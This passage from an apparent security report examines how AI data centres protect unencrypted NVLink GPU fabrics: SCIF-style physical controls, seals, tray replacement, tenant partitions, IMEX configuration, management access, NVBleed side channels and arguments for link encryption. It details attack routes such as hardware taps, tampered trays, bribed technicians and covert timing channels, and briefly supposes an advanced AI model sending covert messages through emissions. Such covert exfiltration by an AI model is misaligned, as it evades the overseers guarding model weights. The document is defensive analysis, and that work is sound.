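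All three make a tap harder without ruling it out, and the reply includes a caveat for each. The first depends on the equipment staying scarce. The second concerns Hopper's circuit boards and may matter less in an NVL72 rack, where NVLink also runs through removable cable cartridges. The third depends on the customer recognising an attack, though faulty hardware could cause the same symptoms.

Encryption can also create problems in Protected PCIe mode, even on the slower link between CPU and GPU. Each encrypted transfer needs a number not yet used with the same key. If those numbers run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. Protected PCIe cannot replace its keys during a job, so the customer has to restart the virtual machine to get new ones, which would be inconvenient during a training run that lasts for months. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could record the encrypted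 traffic between restarts and try to break the key.

Protected PCIe is poorly suited to large training clusters because it does not support GPUDirect RDMA. A frontier model developer would probably leave the mode off and rely on the perimeter to protect both kinds of link. The Hopper case is therefore better evidence about customers who rent a single server than about companies that train the largest models.

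### Where one organisation owns the cluster

The perimeter argument is strongest for a developer that owns the cluster, controls the building and uses each rack for one job at a time. No other tenant shares the fabric, and every GPU processes data that the developer is entitled to see. The developer chooses the guards, can inspect the racks at any time and bears most of the loss if the perimeter fails, so it has the means and the incentive to protect the racks well.

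Trusting everyone inside the building is harder. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 NVL72 racks, with some 37,500 compute and switch trays. If technicians repaired or replaced only 1% of those trays in a year, they would open racks about 375 times, or slightly more than once a day. Each visit gives someone a legitimate reason to handle the hardware. The owner has to supervise these visits and check the replacement parts, since a tray that someone tampered with before delivery would enter the building as a normal shipment.

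A perimeter that would stop criminals may not stop a state that can bribe an employee or work through a supplier. A well-guarded site should do better than the weakly defended company in RAND's estimates, but a developer that expects state attackers still has little reason to rely on the perimeter alone.

The owner should also be careful about extending this argument to the scale-out network, where the case for relying on physical protection is much weaker. NVLink is short and enclosed, but the scale-out network runs between racks and sometimes between rooms, so there is more cable to guard and more people can reach it. In sharded training, it may carry the same weights as NVLink. NIST's draft would allow an operator to leave that network unencrypted as well, if encryption is impractical and the network is private.

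### Where customers rent or share the hardware

Renting a whole server or rack keeps other tenants off the fabric but leaves the provider in charge of the building. Customers choose confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the cloud provider, but with Protected PCIe the safety of their NVLink traffic still depends on the provider's locks, guards and technicians. Attestation can confirm the firmware and settings of each GPU and switch, but it does not solve this problem because a passive tap need not change any of them.

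The customer has to fall back on contracts and audits. Under the Revision 4 commentary in STIG Viewer, organisations that could not obtain enough assurance by contract had to add compensating controls or explicitly accept the extra risk. Many customers can accept it because they mainly worry about hackers or a curious administrator, and the mode gives real protection against both. It offers much less to customers who distrust the provider itself or fear that a government could compel it to cooperate.

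The argument largely fails in a shared rack, because the potential attacker is a customer already inside the perimeter. Guards cannot keep that customer out, and it doesn't help that outside computers cannot reach NVLink. *CryptMPI* argues that the move to cloud computing upended older assumptions about supercomputing security for a similar reason.

Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues list attacks between tenants as a major threat in the computing zone. They warn that direct memory access between machines can bypass the protections of the operating system. Depending on the configuration, an attacker with full administrative rights on one compute node may have them throughout the system. The draft overlay requires operators to clear a GPU's memory before they assign it to the next user. This does not protect tenants who use the rack at the same time, so the operator also has to divide the fabric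 into partitions that no tenant can change.

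## How physical controls protect the rack

An operator that leaves NVLink unencrypted relies on a series of physical barriers, from the fence around the site to the cable cartridges at the back of the rack. Few would stop a determined intruder for long. Most slow the intruder down, raise an alarm or leave evidence of the intrusion, so their value depends on whether guards arrive in time and whether anyone checks the evidence.

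### From the fence to the cable

| Layer | What it prevents | What it only detects | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site perimeter | Casual entry and unchecked vehicles | Someone climbing or cutting the fence | Gate records, guard reports, damage |
| Data hall | Entry without valid credentials | Forced entry, or movement when the hall should be empty | Entry records, alarm history, damage |
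| Cage | Access by people with other business in the hall | Someone cutting or climbing the mesh | Lock records, cut mesh |
| Rack | Casual opening | Forced or unexpected opening, if the doors have sensors | Door records, broken seals, tool marks |
| Tray | Very little | Removal or opening | Broken or mismatched seals, a record of lost links |
| Cable | Very little | A tap or a swapped cartridge, if someone inspects or measures it | Broken seals, changed electrical readings |

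Commercial data centres already have many of these layers. Locksmith Ledger's *Growing Opportunities in Data Center Security* (2026) describes protection from the perimeter fence to individual server cabinets. The barriers get weaker closer to the rack. A stranger would struggle to enter the hall, but someone standing behind an open rack probably needs only hand tools to reach the fabric.

### Building the data hall like a government secure facility

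The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which must meet Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues borrows from these rules for its "Red Zones", the areas that house its protected network. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, concentrates on the computing environment, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Designers therefore have to look elsewhere for rules about walls and doors.

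The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) contains the detailed rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with bars or grilles across most vents larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres). The suggested standard wall is three layers of gypsum board on studs. Builders add steel mesh or plywood if secret material stays out in the room overnight and the site has no outer layer of security. The reinforced wall is meant to delay intruders until guards arrive. At many sites abroad, it should resist forced entry for five minutes, and guards should respond within that time.

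Inside the United States, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if staff lock all secret material in approved containers when they leave. If material stays out, guards have five minutes, or 15 if the site has an outer layer such as a fenced compound. A running GPU rack cannot be locked in an approved container, so the limits for material left out are relevant. An intruder could damage a rack in 15 minutes but would probably struggle to fit a working tap and hide the traces. After an alarm, a cleared employee must inspect the room before resetting the system.

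Staff arm the motion sensors only when the last person leaves. If technicians are in a large data hall around the clock, the sensors are rarely on and the operator depends on its door controls. Where nobody watches the entrance, the door must check any two of a badge, a PIN and a biometric such as a fingerprint. It must have no more than a one in 10,000 chance of admitting an unauthorised person.

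An employee can still hold the door for someone else. An entry vestibule, or mantrap, reduces that risk with two interlocking doors. The government specification recommends a vestibule only where practical, to block the view into the room and muffle sound. The SL5 draft requires one at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, with sensors that detect people following others in.

A SCIF may have cameras outside its entrance, but the SL5 draft bans them inside Red Zones because someone could use a compromised camera to spy on the room. An operator that follows the draft therefore has no video of what happens behind a rack. A commercial operator that keeps its cameras has that video but also has to secure the cameras.

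ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs* states that a government SCIF needs official accreditation before anyone uses it. Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager can accredit the hall, so the company that needs the hall open would also decide whether it is secure enough.

The government rules are also changing. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a 2025 update on radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats as the largest in 15 years. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) says that US facilities must comply with ICD 705 by the end of 2028. But on 4 May 2026, officials withdrew the compliance plans tied to that deadline, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (Cushman & Wakefield, 2026). The 2021 specification remains in force until a revision appears. A developer that waits for the revision may lose time, because planning, building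 and accrediting a secure facility usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer.

### Cages, locks and seals

A cage is a mesh enclosure that separates a group of racks from the rest of the hall. Its nearest government equivalent is a compartmented area, a space inside a SCIF for people cleared for a particular programme. If the SCIF meets the standard for leaving material out overnight, a private office inside it with an access-controlled door is enough to protect that material. A cage can also be lightly built because the hall already keeps outsiders away.

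The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security requirements for the government's classified systems, has rules for protecting unencrypted cables that are also useful for rack locks. Its instruction CNSSI 7003, *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), specifies locks that must resist secret manipulation but need not resist brute force. The same reasoning suits a rack door, because forcing the lock leaves obvious damage, while picking it or copying the key may leave none.

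The instruction also uses tamper-evident seals with serial numbers, which inspectors compare with their records. An operator could put similar seals on rack doors, trays and cable cartridges. A broken seal or a wrong number shows that someone has been there, but not what they did. If staff check the seals once a week, they may have to search a week of entry records to find out who it was. The operator also has to guard the spare seals and the seal records, because someone with access to both can hide a visit by fitting a new seal and changing the recorded number.

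Cables are difficult to inspect by eye, particularly when thousands of them sit inside closed cartridges. CNSSI 7003 recommends recording a line's electrical characteristics at installation and comparing later readings with them. One suitable instrument, a time-domain reflectometer, sends a pulse down a wire and times the echoes. If the signal travels at speed v and an echo returns after time t, the distance to whatever caused it is

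d = vt/2.

A signal typically travels 20 centimetres per nanosecond, so an echo that takes 10 nanoseconds there and back comes from a point one metre away. A new echo could indicate a tap, but a damaged cable or loose connector could also cause one. The instruction requires these measurements only where equipment and expertise are available. On NVLink, the operator would probably have to take the link out of service to make them.

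### Why protected distribution systems stop at the secure room

A protected distribution system guards unencrypted cables that pass through an area with weaker controls than their data requires, such as a corridor between two secure rooms. Both ends must be in areas secure enough for the data. Depending on the surroundings, CNSS allows several kinds of protection:

- metal conduit with permanently sealed joints, usually with a gap behind it so that inspectors can see all sides;
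- conduit buried at least a metre deep;
- an alarmed conduit, with security staff able to respond within 15 minutes;
- a cable that someone watches at all times.

The instruction emphasizes detecting an attack more than preventing one. For a Top Secret line in conduit, inspectors normally check the whole route at random times, twice a day in a low-threat area and four times a day in a medium-threat one. They also do a more thorough technical inspection one to four times a year. CNSS prohibits these systems in areas without access controls and prefers encryption for links between sites.

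Under CNSSI 7003, Top Secret data does not need a protected distribution system while it stays within an area controlled at the Top Secret level. NVLink cables stay inside the rack, so they never cross a less secure area, and their protection depends on the hall and the rack enclosure. Optical links between racks could need such a system if they passed through a less secure area.

The SL5 draft is stricter about cables that leave the Red Zone, the part of the network that holds the most important models. It requires a protected distribution system for all traffic leaving the zone, even if that traffic is encrypted.

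The instruction's legal basis is a 1990 presidential directive that the government rescinded on 12 June 2026, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). The memorandum that replaced the directive also re-established CNSS. A defence checklist dated 17 June, in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Documentation* (2026), still refers to the 2015 instruction, so the instruction appears to remain in use.

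### Stray emissions and shielded racks

Electronic equipment emits electromagnetic signals, and someone with a sensitive receiver can sometimes recover data from them without touching the equipment. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on this problem. In a SCIF, a specialist decides whether the building needs shielding, based partly on how much the signals weaken before they reach space the operator does not control. The SL5 draft requires shielding around every Red Zone, and power conditioning so that nobody can read activity from the electricity supply. It also bans wireless devices.

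For machines that process the most important models, the draft adds shielded rack enclosures that meet NSA 94-106, a specification from the US National Security Agency. They must reduce signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. In terms of field strength, this means

20 log₁₀(E₁/E₂) = 100, so E₁/E₂ = 100,000,

where E₁ is the field without the shield and E₂ the field with it. The corresponding reduction in power is a factor of 10 billion.

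ETS-Lindgren already sells enclosures at this level that can hold a full-size rack. Fitting one around an NVL72 rack would still be difficult, because coolant pipes, power cables and network fibres all need openings that do not let signals out.

The 10-gigahertz limit may also be too low for NVLink. Each link in a GB300 rack carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction over a few wires, so a large part of its signal probably lies above 10 gigahertz. A shield may well block those frequencies too, but a certificate for NSA 94-106 would not prove that it does.

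Shielding can also block a radio transmitter inside the rack, so an attacker who installed a tap would need another way to get the data out. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced AI model might send covert messages by varying a machine's emissions. But shielding doesn't stop a technician from later carrying away a recording device. Fisher's claim that a properly built SCIF is "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques" is too strong, because people still have to enter it to do maintenance.

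### Replacing a failed switch tray

Suppose one of the nine switch trays in an NVL72 rack fails. Neither the SL5 draft nor the government rules give a procedure for this specific repair, but together they suggest how a careful operator would do it.

One engineer writes a work order that names the rack, the tray and the people who will replace the tray. A second engineer checks the fault in the logs and approves the order. The SL5 draft requires such dual approval for sensitive operations but lets each organisation decide which operations count as sensitive. An attacker who can cause or fake a fault can still choose when technicians open a rack, and which one they open.

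The replacement tray comes from a locked store, where staff check its serial number against the supplier's records. A matching number alone is little evidence against tampering, because someone who altered a genuine tray in the factory, in transit or in the store would have no reason to change it. The draft recommends buying from vetted manufacturers and inspecting critical parts before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

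Two authorised people must be present in the Red Zone at all times. A fully cleared employee must continuously escort any technician who works for a vendor or lacks the highest internal clearance, and the operator must log everything that technician does. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires uncleared workers doing telecommunications maintenance in SCIFs to have an escort who understands the technology. The same rule makes sense here, because an escort who does not know what a switch tray should look like could watch a technician install a tap without realising it.

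At the rack, the pair check the seals, remove the failed tray and inspect the exposed connectors. CNSSI 7003 suggests using photographs or drawings from the original installation for comparison. An operator following the SL5 draft would need an exception to its camera ban to take such photographs. Removing the tray and inspecting the connectors is probably the riskiest part of the job, because the fabric is exposed and one person can easily block the other's view in a narrow aisle. The pair then insert the new tray, fit new seals and record their numbers.

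The tray stays out of service while engineers install approved firmware and check its digital signature. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for AI cloud providers, calls for wiping memory and resetting basic system settings when staff replace hardware. It also requires secure boot, which lets a machine start only with approved software. These measures work much better against altered software than against altered hardware, because a malicious chip on the circuit board might leave the firmware untouched or interfere with the check.

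Before the tray returns to service, the engineers test its links and compare the results with earlier ones. A passive tap might cause no errors, so normal traffic does not rule one out. Because an idle rack is expensive, the engineers may still feel pressure to skip the slower checks once traffic is flowing normally.

A failed tray may still contain logs, settings or passwords, so the operator should wipe or destroy its storage before it leaves the site. Returning the tray under warranty could expose this data if it is too badly damaged to wipe. Tampering may have caused the failure, so the operator should keep the tray locked up until someone has examined it, before destroying it.

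### Parts altered before delivery

Locks and guards cannot keep out parts altered before delivery, so Thiergart and colleagues propose checks on suppliers and their subcontractors, including background checks on people who develop critical hardware. They also want chipmakers to protect against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend using several suppliers where possible, but this helps little with the fabric because NVSwitch chips come only from NVIDIA.

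The draft also calls for testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Extending this to switch trays would catch widespread tampering but could easily miss a targeted attack. A cluster of 1,400 NVL72 racks has 12,600 switch trays. Suppose the operator inspects a random 5% of them and always recognises an altered tray. If an attacker has altered k trays, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

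1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The chance is about 92% with 50 altered trays and 5% with only one. One tray handles about a ninth of a rack's NVLink traffic.

Inspecting every tray would close that gap but cost much more, and inspectors could still miss some tampering. An X-ray might reveal an extra component if the inspector has a trustworthy tray to compare it with. A change inside a chip would be much harder to find. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other security mechanism.

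### Authorised staff who act badly

Door records show that an employee entered the hall, but not whether that employee did only the assigned work. The SL5 draft addresses this mainly through vetting, monitoring and the two-person rule. Staff with the highest clearance complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, attend interviews and are screened again every 13 months. The draft acknowledges that private companies have limited ability to investigate people and may need government help.

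The two-person rule forces an attacker to recruit both members of a pair. NIST's guidance recommends rotating such duties to make collusion harder. Suppose 40 technicians work in random pairs and an attacker has bribed two of them. There are 780 possible pairs, so the chance that the two work together on any one job is 1 in 780. But a 100,000-GPU cluster might need 375 tray replacements or repairs a year, which makes the chance of at least one such job

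1 − (779/780)³⁷⁵ ≈ 38%.

With three bribed technicians, the figure rises to about 76%.

A separate inspection after each job would help much more. If a second random pair checked the work and never missed a tap, the attacker would need four bribed technicians on the same job. If exactly four of the 40 technicians were bribed, the chance of all four being assigned to the same job at least once in a year would be about 0.4%. The risk would be higher if technicians could swap shifts or an inspector missed a well-hidden device.

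## How partitions and management access protect the fabric

Locks and guards do little against an attacker who comes in over the network or a tenant who is already allowed to use part of the rack. Against them, the operator of an unencrypted fabric relies on switch settings, permission checks in the compute trays, and tight limits on who can change either.

### Why firewalls do not govern NVLink

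Firewalls and virtual networks have no effect on NVLink traffic. A firewall uses details such as IP addresses and port numbers to decide which packets to let through a network card or switch. A virtual network labels packets so that Ethernet switches keep one customer's traffic apart from another's. To a program, using NVLink looks like reading and writing memory, and the traffic bypasses the network cards and carries no IP addresses, port numbers or virtual network labels.

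NVIDIA's *Overview* of memory sharing explains how this works between two compute trays:

1. A program on one tray reserves some GPU memory and obtains a handle, a token that identifies it. The GPU driver also gives the memory a fabric address, which other GPUs in the NVLink domain can use.
2. The program sends the handle to a partner program on the other tray.
3. The partner asks its own driver to import the memory. The driver looks up the fabric address and maps it to an address that the partner can use.
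4. When the partner reads or writes at that address, its GPU sends NVLink packets to the GPU that holds the memory.

Once the mapping exists, the operating systems do not handle the reads and writes, so security software on the trays cannot inspect them. The operator has to decide in advance which GPUs can exchange packets and which programs can map which memory.

Partitions determine which GPUs can exchange packets. As NVIDIA (2025) describes in its partition guide for GB200 racks, the control software sets up routing on the GPUs and switches so that memory traffic stays inside the partition. The software also assigns each GPU a partition key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. The key is only a label and does not encrypt traffic. According to NVIDIA's switch manual, GPUs in different partitions have no communication path.

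Permission to map memory depends on a separate program, the Import/Export Service (IMEX). The main components are:

| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NMX-Controller | A switch tray | Receives requests to create or change partitions |
| Fabric Manager | The same switch tray | Finds the GPUs and switches and assigns GPUs to partitions |
| NVLink Subnet Manager | The same switch tray | Manages the switches, using software adapted from InfiniBand |
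| IMEX | The compute trays | Coordinates memory sharing between trays |

The three programs on the switch tray together form the fabric controller.

### Dividing a rack between two tenants

Suppose a cloud provider wants to split a rack's 18 compute trays evenly between two tenants. Each tenant first requests a logical partition in NVIDIA's Infra Controller, a management system for such providers. Nothing changes in the rack until the tenant launches machines and assigns their GPUs to that partition. Infra Controller then asks the NMX-Controller to create the real partition, over a connection that the provider has already set up and secured with certificates. NVIDIA says that one set of certificates has to serve every rack on the site, so someone who stole Infra Controller's private key might be able to command every NMX-Controller there.

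An administrator can also divide the rack by hand. In NVIDIA's example, the administrator does this by logging in to the switch that runs the controller. The command line adds only one GPU at a time, so filling two partitions of 36 takes 72 commands, but a programming interface can add GPUs in batches. NVIDIA's sample batch command connects to the controller from that same switch, without encryption or a password. Anyone who can log in to the switch may therefore be able to change the partitions.

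The controller takes a few seconds to set up a partition. Each GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, and each NVLink connection serves only one tenant.

A GPU joining a partition may still hold the previous tenant's data. NVIDIA recommends resetting each GPU when it joins, which clears its memory, its registers and any old routing information. In NVIDIA's example, the GPUs also reported the wrong partition number until they were reset. NVIDIA requires AI cloud providers to do the same wipe and reset between tenants as after a hardware replacement, and to erase the drives by destroying their encryption keys.

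Next, the provider gives IMEX on each tray a list of the trays that may share memory. Trays with a common list form an IMEX domain. AWS's *Configure UltraServer instances* describes a script that writes a new list for every job. On clusters that use Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* by default starts a separate set of IMEX programs for each multi-tray workload. A provider can therefore separate jobs that share a partition, but this separation depends on software in the compute trays, not on the switches.

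Several users may also share one IMEX domain. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* explains how to isolate them with channels, special files that give a user access to memory sharing. Each user should be able to open exactly one channel, and it must have the same number on every tray. The driver always picks the lowest-numbered channel that a user can open. In NVIDIA's example of a mistake, two users have their own channels, 1 and 2, but both can also open channel 0, so the driver puts both on channel 0 and they lose their isolation. Channels disappear when a tray reboots, so NVIDIA recommends automating the set-up.

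### Where the division can break down

Extended GPU Memory lets the two GPUs attached to each Grace CPU in a GB200 rack use part of that CPU's memory. If the GPUs belong to different tenants, this breaks the isolation between them without involving NVLink. NVIDIA recommends leaving the feature on only when each partition consists of whole compute trays. The nine-tray split meets this condition, but a partition of one, two or three GPUs does not. NVIDIA's guide gives the same command for turning the feature on and off, so an administrator should check the setting that each GPU reports.

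Restarting the controller can also remove the division between partitions. The controller normally saves its partitions and restores them afterward, but if an administrator has configured it to erase its saved state, a rack with standard settings comes back with all 72 GPUs in one partition. According to the July 2025 guide, a controller restarted on a different switch tray cannot recover the saved settings. For a shared rack, it is safer to turn off the default partition, so that no GPU can communicate over NVLink until an administrator assigns it to a partition. However, a rack that loses its settings then stays out of service until someone restores them.

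An administrator can define a partition by rack slot or by the GPUs' unique identifiers. If the partition is defined by slot, the GPUs in a replacement tray join it automatically, even if someone has tampered with the tray. If it is defined by identifier, new GPUs stay outside until an administrator adds them, which gives the operator another chance to inspect the tray after it is installed.

Partitions do not protect availability. Every partition in an NVL72 rack uses every switch, so a failed switch cuts off NVLink for all tenants. NVIDIA also tells operators to delete every partition in the rack before they work on a switch tray or cable cartridge, so a hardware fault affecting one tenant can interrupt every tenant's work.

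IMEX's programs coordinate over the ordinary network, and NVIDIA's *IMEX Service Config Options* shows that authentication and encryption for their messages are off by default. With these defaults, IMEX cannot cryptographically verify that a message comes from a tray on its list, so the operator must rely on controls in the ordinary network, such as a firewall, to keep impostors out. The messages describe memory mappings and contain no model data, and an impostor would probably still need a GPU in the right partition to reach any memory. NVIDIA's requirements for cloud providers call for encryption and mutual authentication on all traffic inside the data centre and into it, so a provider that follows them should change the defaults.

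### Checking that the tenants are separate

An administrator can start by querying each GPU for its cluster ID, which identifies the NVLink domain, and its clique ID, which should match the partition number. In NVIDIA's example, nine trays report clique 1 and nine report clique 2 after partitioning. One of the 18 trays in the sample output also has a different cluster ID from the rest, but the instructions don't mention it, which shows how easily a person can miss an anomaly.

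IMEX has an automatic check that compares these IDs and the security settings across all the trays in a domain. NVIDIA's *IMEX Daemon Command Service* describes several ways to misread its results. If a tray does not answer in time, or its settings withhold the details, the result is only a "partial pass". The tool also returns a success code even when a check fails, so a script has to read the full report. The check tests only whether the trays' settings match, so trays can pass the encryption check with encryption turned off, as they all do in NVIDIA's example of a healthy domain.

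After set-up, the Infra Controller regularly compares the actual partitions with those tenants have requested and corrects any differences. It normally starts a pass every minute but skips racks where nothing appears to have changed. By default, it also runs a full check every ten minutes, which would catch a change made directly on the fabric controller. An attacker with access to the fabric controller could therefore keep a partition altered for several minutes. If the attacker changed the Infra Controller's own records instead, the system would enforce the attacker's version.

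None of these checks involves trying to cross the boundary. A more direct test would be to run a program in each partition that tries to map memory in the other, and confirm that both attempts fail. The operator could repeat this after every restart or partition change.

### Protecting the management plane

Partitions protect the fabric only if the people and software that can change them are trustworthy. NVIDIA requires AI cloud providers to put baseboard management controllers on a dedicated, restricted network with no direct access from the internet or the company's general network. Administrators reach this network through a jump server, a hardened machine that is the only entrance. The network can have its own switches, or it can share switches with other traffic and be kept separate by configuration. Dedicated switches are safer because a configuration mistake on shared switches could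 connect the networks.

The provider also has to divide authority. In NVIDIA's guide for GB200 racks, administrators create partitions and perform maintenance, while tenants run jobs and can view the state of their own GPUs. Tenants don't need to log in to a switch. Administrators must use multi-factor authentication, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to get in. It would make sense to treat partition changes as sensitive operations under the SL5 draft, so that a second person would have to approve each one.

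Signed firmware makes it harder for an intruder who gets in to install a hidden copying function on a switch. The intruder could still use the approved software to move a GPU into another partition, so the operator also needs logs.

NVIDIA requires providers to log management commands, logins and access decisions, and to keep the records for at least 30 days. That minimum is short for an operator worried about state attackers, since RAND's OC4 attackers may spend a year on one operation. Records of partition changes and failed memory imports deserve particular attention. The Infra Controller counts the partition changes it makes, and NVIDIA treats any change in a settled system as an anomaly. IMEX counts failed attempts to import memory, including those that fail for lack of permission. These failures are not always attacks, since the permission errors in NVIDIA's sample output accompany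 a driver message that the memory was already in use.

Restricting management access and patching both matter because NVOS, the switches' operating system, hosts the fabric controller, and a serious flaw in NVOS could undermine the partitions. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists several affected NVOS versions. The August update also covered NVOS for the GB300, but the flaws that AhnLab says could let an attacker gain extra privileges or run code were in Cumulus Linux, an operating system for Ethernet switches.

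NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager is a closer comparison, although it manages InfiniBand networks, not NVLink. In 2024 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that a flaw in its management interface could let an attacker gain privileges and tamper with data by sending a malformed request. An attacker who can reach a fabric's management interface may not need a password if the software has such a flaw. The product also appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026).

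### What BlueField Astra controls

A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate computer, usually on a network card, that runs the provider's software out of the tenant's reach. It is particularly useful when a tenant rents a bare-metal machine, because the tenant then controls the whole operating system and the provider cannot rely on software on the main CPU to enforce its rules.

Vera Rubin NVL72 racks extend this approach with BlueField Astra. Each compute tray has a BlueField-4 DPU with dedicated connections to the ConnectX-9 network adapters. The provider sends its network rules to the DPU through a management port, and the DPU programs the adapters directly. According to NVIDIA, the tenant can use the adapters to move data but cannot see or change their management settings.

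Astra controls network adapters, not NVLink. NVIDIA says the DPU controls "all network I/O" for a compute tray and extends control into the "AI compute fabric", by which it means the scale-out network. The fabric controller still sets the NVLink partitions. Astra might help indirectly, because a provider could use the DPU to limit which trays exchange IMEX messages over the ordinary network.

### What traffic patterns can reveal

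One tenant may be able to learn about another without reading any of its data. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tested this on two older systems: a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and the first version of NVLink, and Google Cloud machines with V100 GPUs and the second version. Neither system had NVSwitch chips, so NVLink connected pairs of GPUs directly.

Researchers found two sources of leakage. The first was contention, the delay when two programs use the same link. A spy program repeatedly sent a 256-byte packet and timed it. When another program sent as little as 4 bytes over the link, the spy's transfer could take more than 10% longer. The second source was the GPU's performance counters, which developers use to measure their own programs. Some counters included every user's traffic on a shared link. A 2019 NVIDIA driver change lets administrators restrict the counters,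 but cloud customers can often install an older driver on their own machines.

The researchers used these signals to identify which of 18 applications a victim was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were machine-learning models. They also tried to identify which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program. They measured success with the F1 score,

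F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the spy's identifications that are correct and R is the share of the victim's runs that the spy identifies correctly. Random guessing would score about 6% for the applications and 2% for the characters. The table gives the best result in each test.

| Test | GPUs | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 applications | Two P100s | 82.7% | 92.2% |
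| 18 applications | Two V100s | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 18 applications | Eight P100s | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| 18 applications | Eight V100s | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| 50 characters | Two V100s | 86.9% | 91.6% |

The spy also succeeded from a separate virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues divided a four-V100 cloud machine into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. An NVLink connection joined the two halves, but neither side used it. The counters on the spy's side still rose and fell with the victim's traffic, and the spy identified the characters with an F1 score of 88.6%. The researchers set up both virtual machines, whereas a real attacker would first have to get one on the same hardware as the victim.

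These attacks recovered no weights or text. The spy also had an easier task than a real attacker might, because it chose from a fixed list of programs whose traffic it had already recorded. Contention can carry data if a program on the victim's side cooperates, for example because an attacker planted it there. Such a program can create a covert channel by deliberately causing delays that signal ones and zeros. The fastest one in the tests carried about 70.6 kilobits per second with a 4.8% error rate. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than 4 milliseconds to send, but the 400-gigabyte Qwen model would take about 17 months.

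Simple defences worked poorly. With the counters limited to one reading per second, the spy still scored above 40% on the characters. Without any counters, it could estimate the traffic from timing and score above 83%. Removing precise clocks would inconvenience legitimate users, and an attacker could build a substitute.

Encryption would not remove these signals. It hides a packet's contents but not when the packet travels or how much capacity it uses, and the spy detects contention by timing its own transfers. NIST's catalogue lists concealing traffic patterns as a separate measure from encrypting contents. To hide the pattern, the GPUs would have to send dummy data whenever they had nothing real to send. If real traffic filled a quarter of a link's capacity, the link would carry four times as much data as needed, using more power and switch capacity.

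It is uncertain how far the results apply to an NVL72 rack, because Zhang and colleagues left the third version of NVLink and NVSwitch systems to future work. Partitions should prevent the contention they measured, because tenants in different partitions do not share links, and NVIDIA says that traffic in one partition cannot affect another. But tenants still share the switch chips, so someone would have to measure whether heavy traffic in one partition slightly delays packets in another, and whether any counter reveals the delay. Mixture-of-experts models would be a good test because the amount of data each GPU receives depends partly on the user's text.

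### What a partition proves

When a developer uses a whole rack for one job, partitions provide little protection. All 72 GPUs need to communicate, so the default partition is the right setting and the rack has no internal boundary. Partitions become useful when the developer runs several jobs in the same rack, such as a valuable model beside an experiment with untrusted code. If each job has its own partition, an intruder who takes over a tray in the experiment cannot use NVLink to reach the model's GPUs without also taking control of the switches or the fabric controller.

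In a shared rack, a correctly configured partition is good evidence that one tenant cannot read another's GPU memory over NVLink. It is not evidence that the tenants' storage or other networks are isolated, which is why NVIDIA calls partitioning "one piece of the puzzle". It also does not show that the provider cleared the GPUs before handing them over.

The tenant can confirm only part of its partition's membership. Its tools show the partition number of its own GPUs, but the full list of GPUs in the partition comes from the administrator's tools. If someone added another GPU to the partition, the tenant's partition number would stay the same. The tenant therefore has to trust the provider's records or, where the system offers it, check an attestation report from the switches.

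## The view that the links should be encrypted

A tenant that cannot see the provider's partition records usually cannot inspect the provider's locks, guards or technicians either. Supporters of link encryption argue that such a tenant should rely on signed reports from the hardware and on keys that the provider never holds, because it can check these remotely.

### Why a renter might not rely on the landlord

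An AI developer that runs its model on racks rented from a cloud company can read the company's audit reports and perhaps tour the building, but an audit covers a past period, and someone could install a tap the day after the tour. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, a model's owner wants to keep the weights and architecture confidential without having to trust the company that hosts the model or the customers whose data it processes.

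Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the large software company Databricks, looked at several neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in GPU rental) and found only one that seemed to separate its customers well enough to consider. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, he had spoken to leading neoclouds that lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. This is one executive's opinion, but many renters have less expertise than Databricks and would find it harder to judge a provider's perimeter.

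Some cloud providers accept the argument. When CoreWeave, a large neocloud, introduced a security programme in October 2026, it said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". CoreWeave was advertising a product, but it was also admitting that its customers had been relying on such promises.

Attestation lets the customer withhold the key to its encrypted weights until the rented machine passes a check. A developer that rents in ten buildings can run the same check in each, instead of assessing the guards at every site. Attestation can also protect users' data. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests that a phone cannot handle, to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. NVIDIA says its technology lets systems verify, before sending any sensitive data, that nobody has tampered with those machines.

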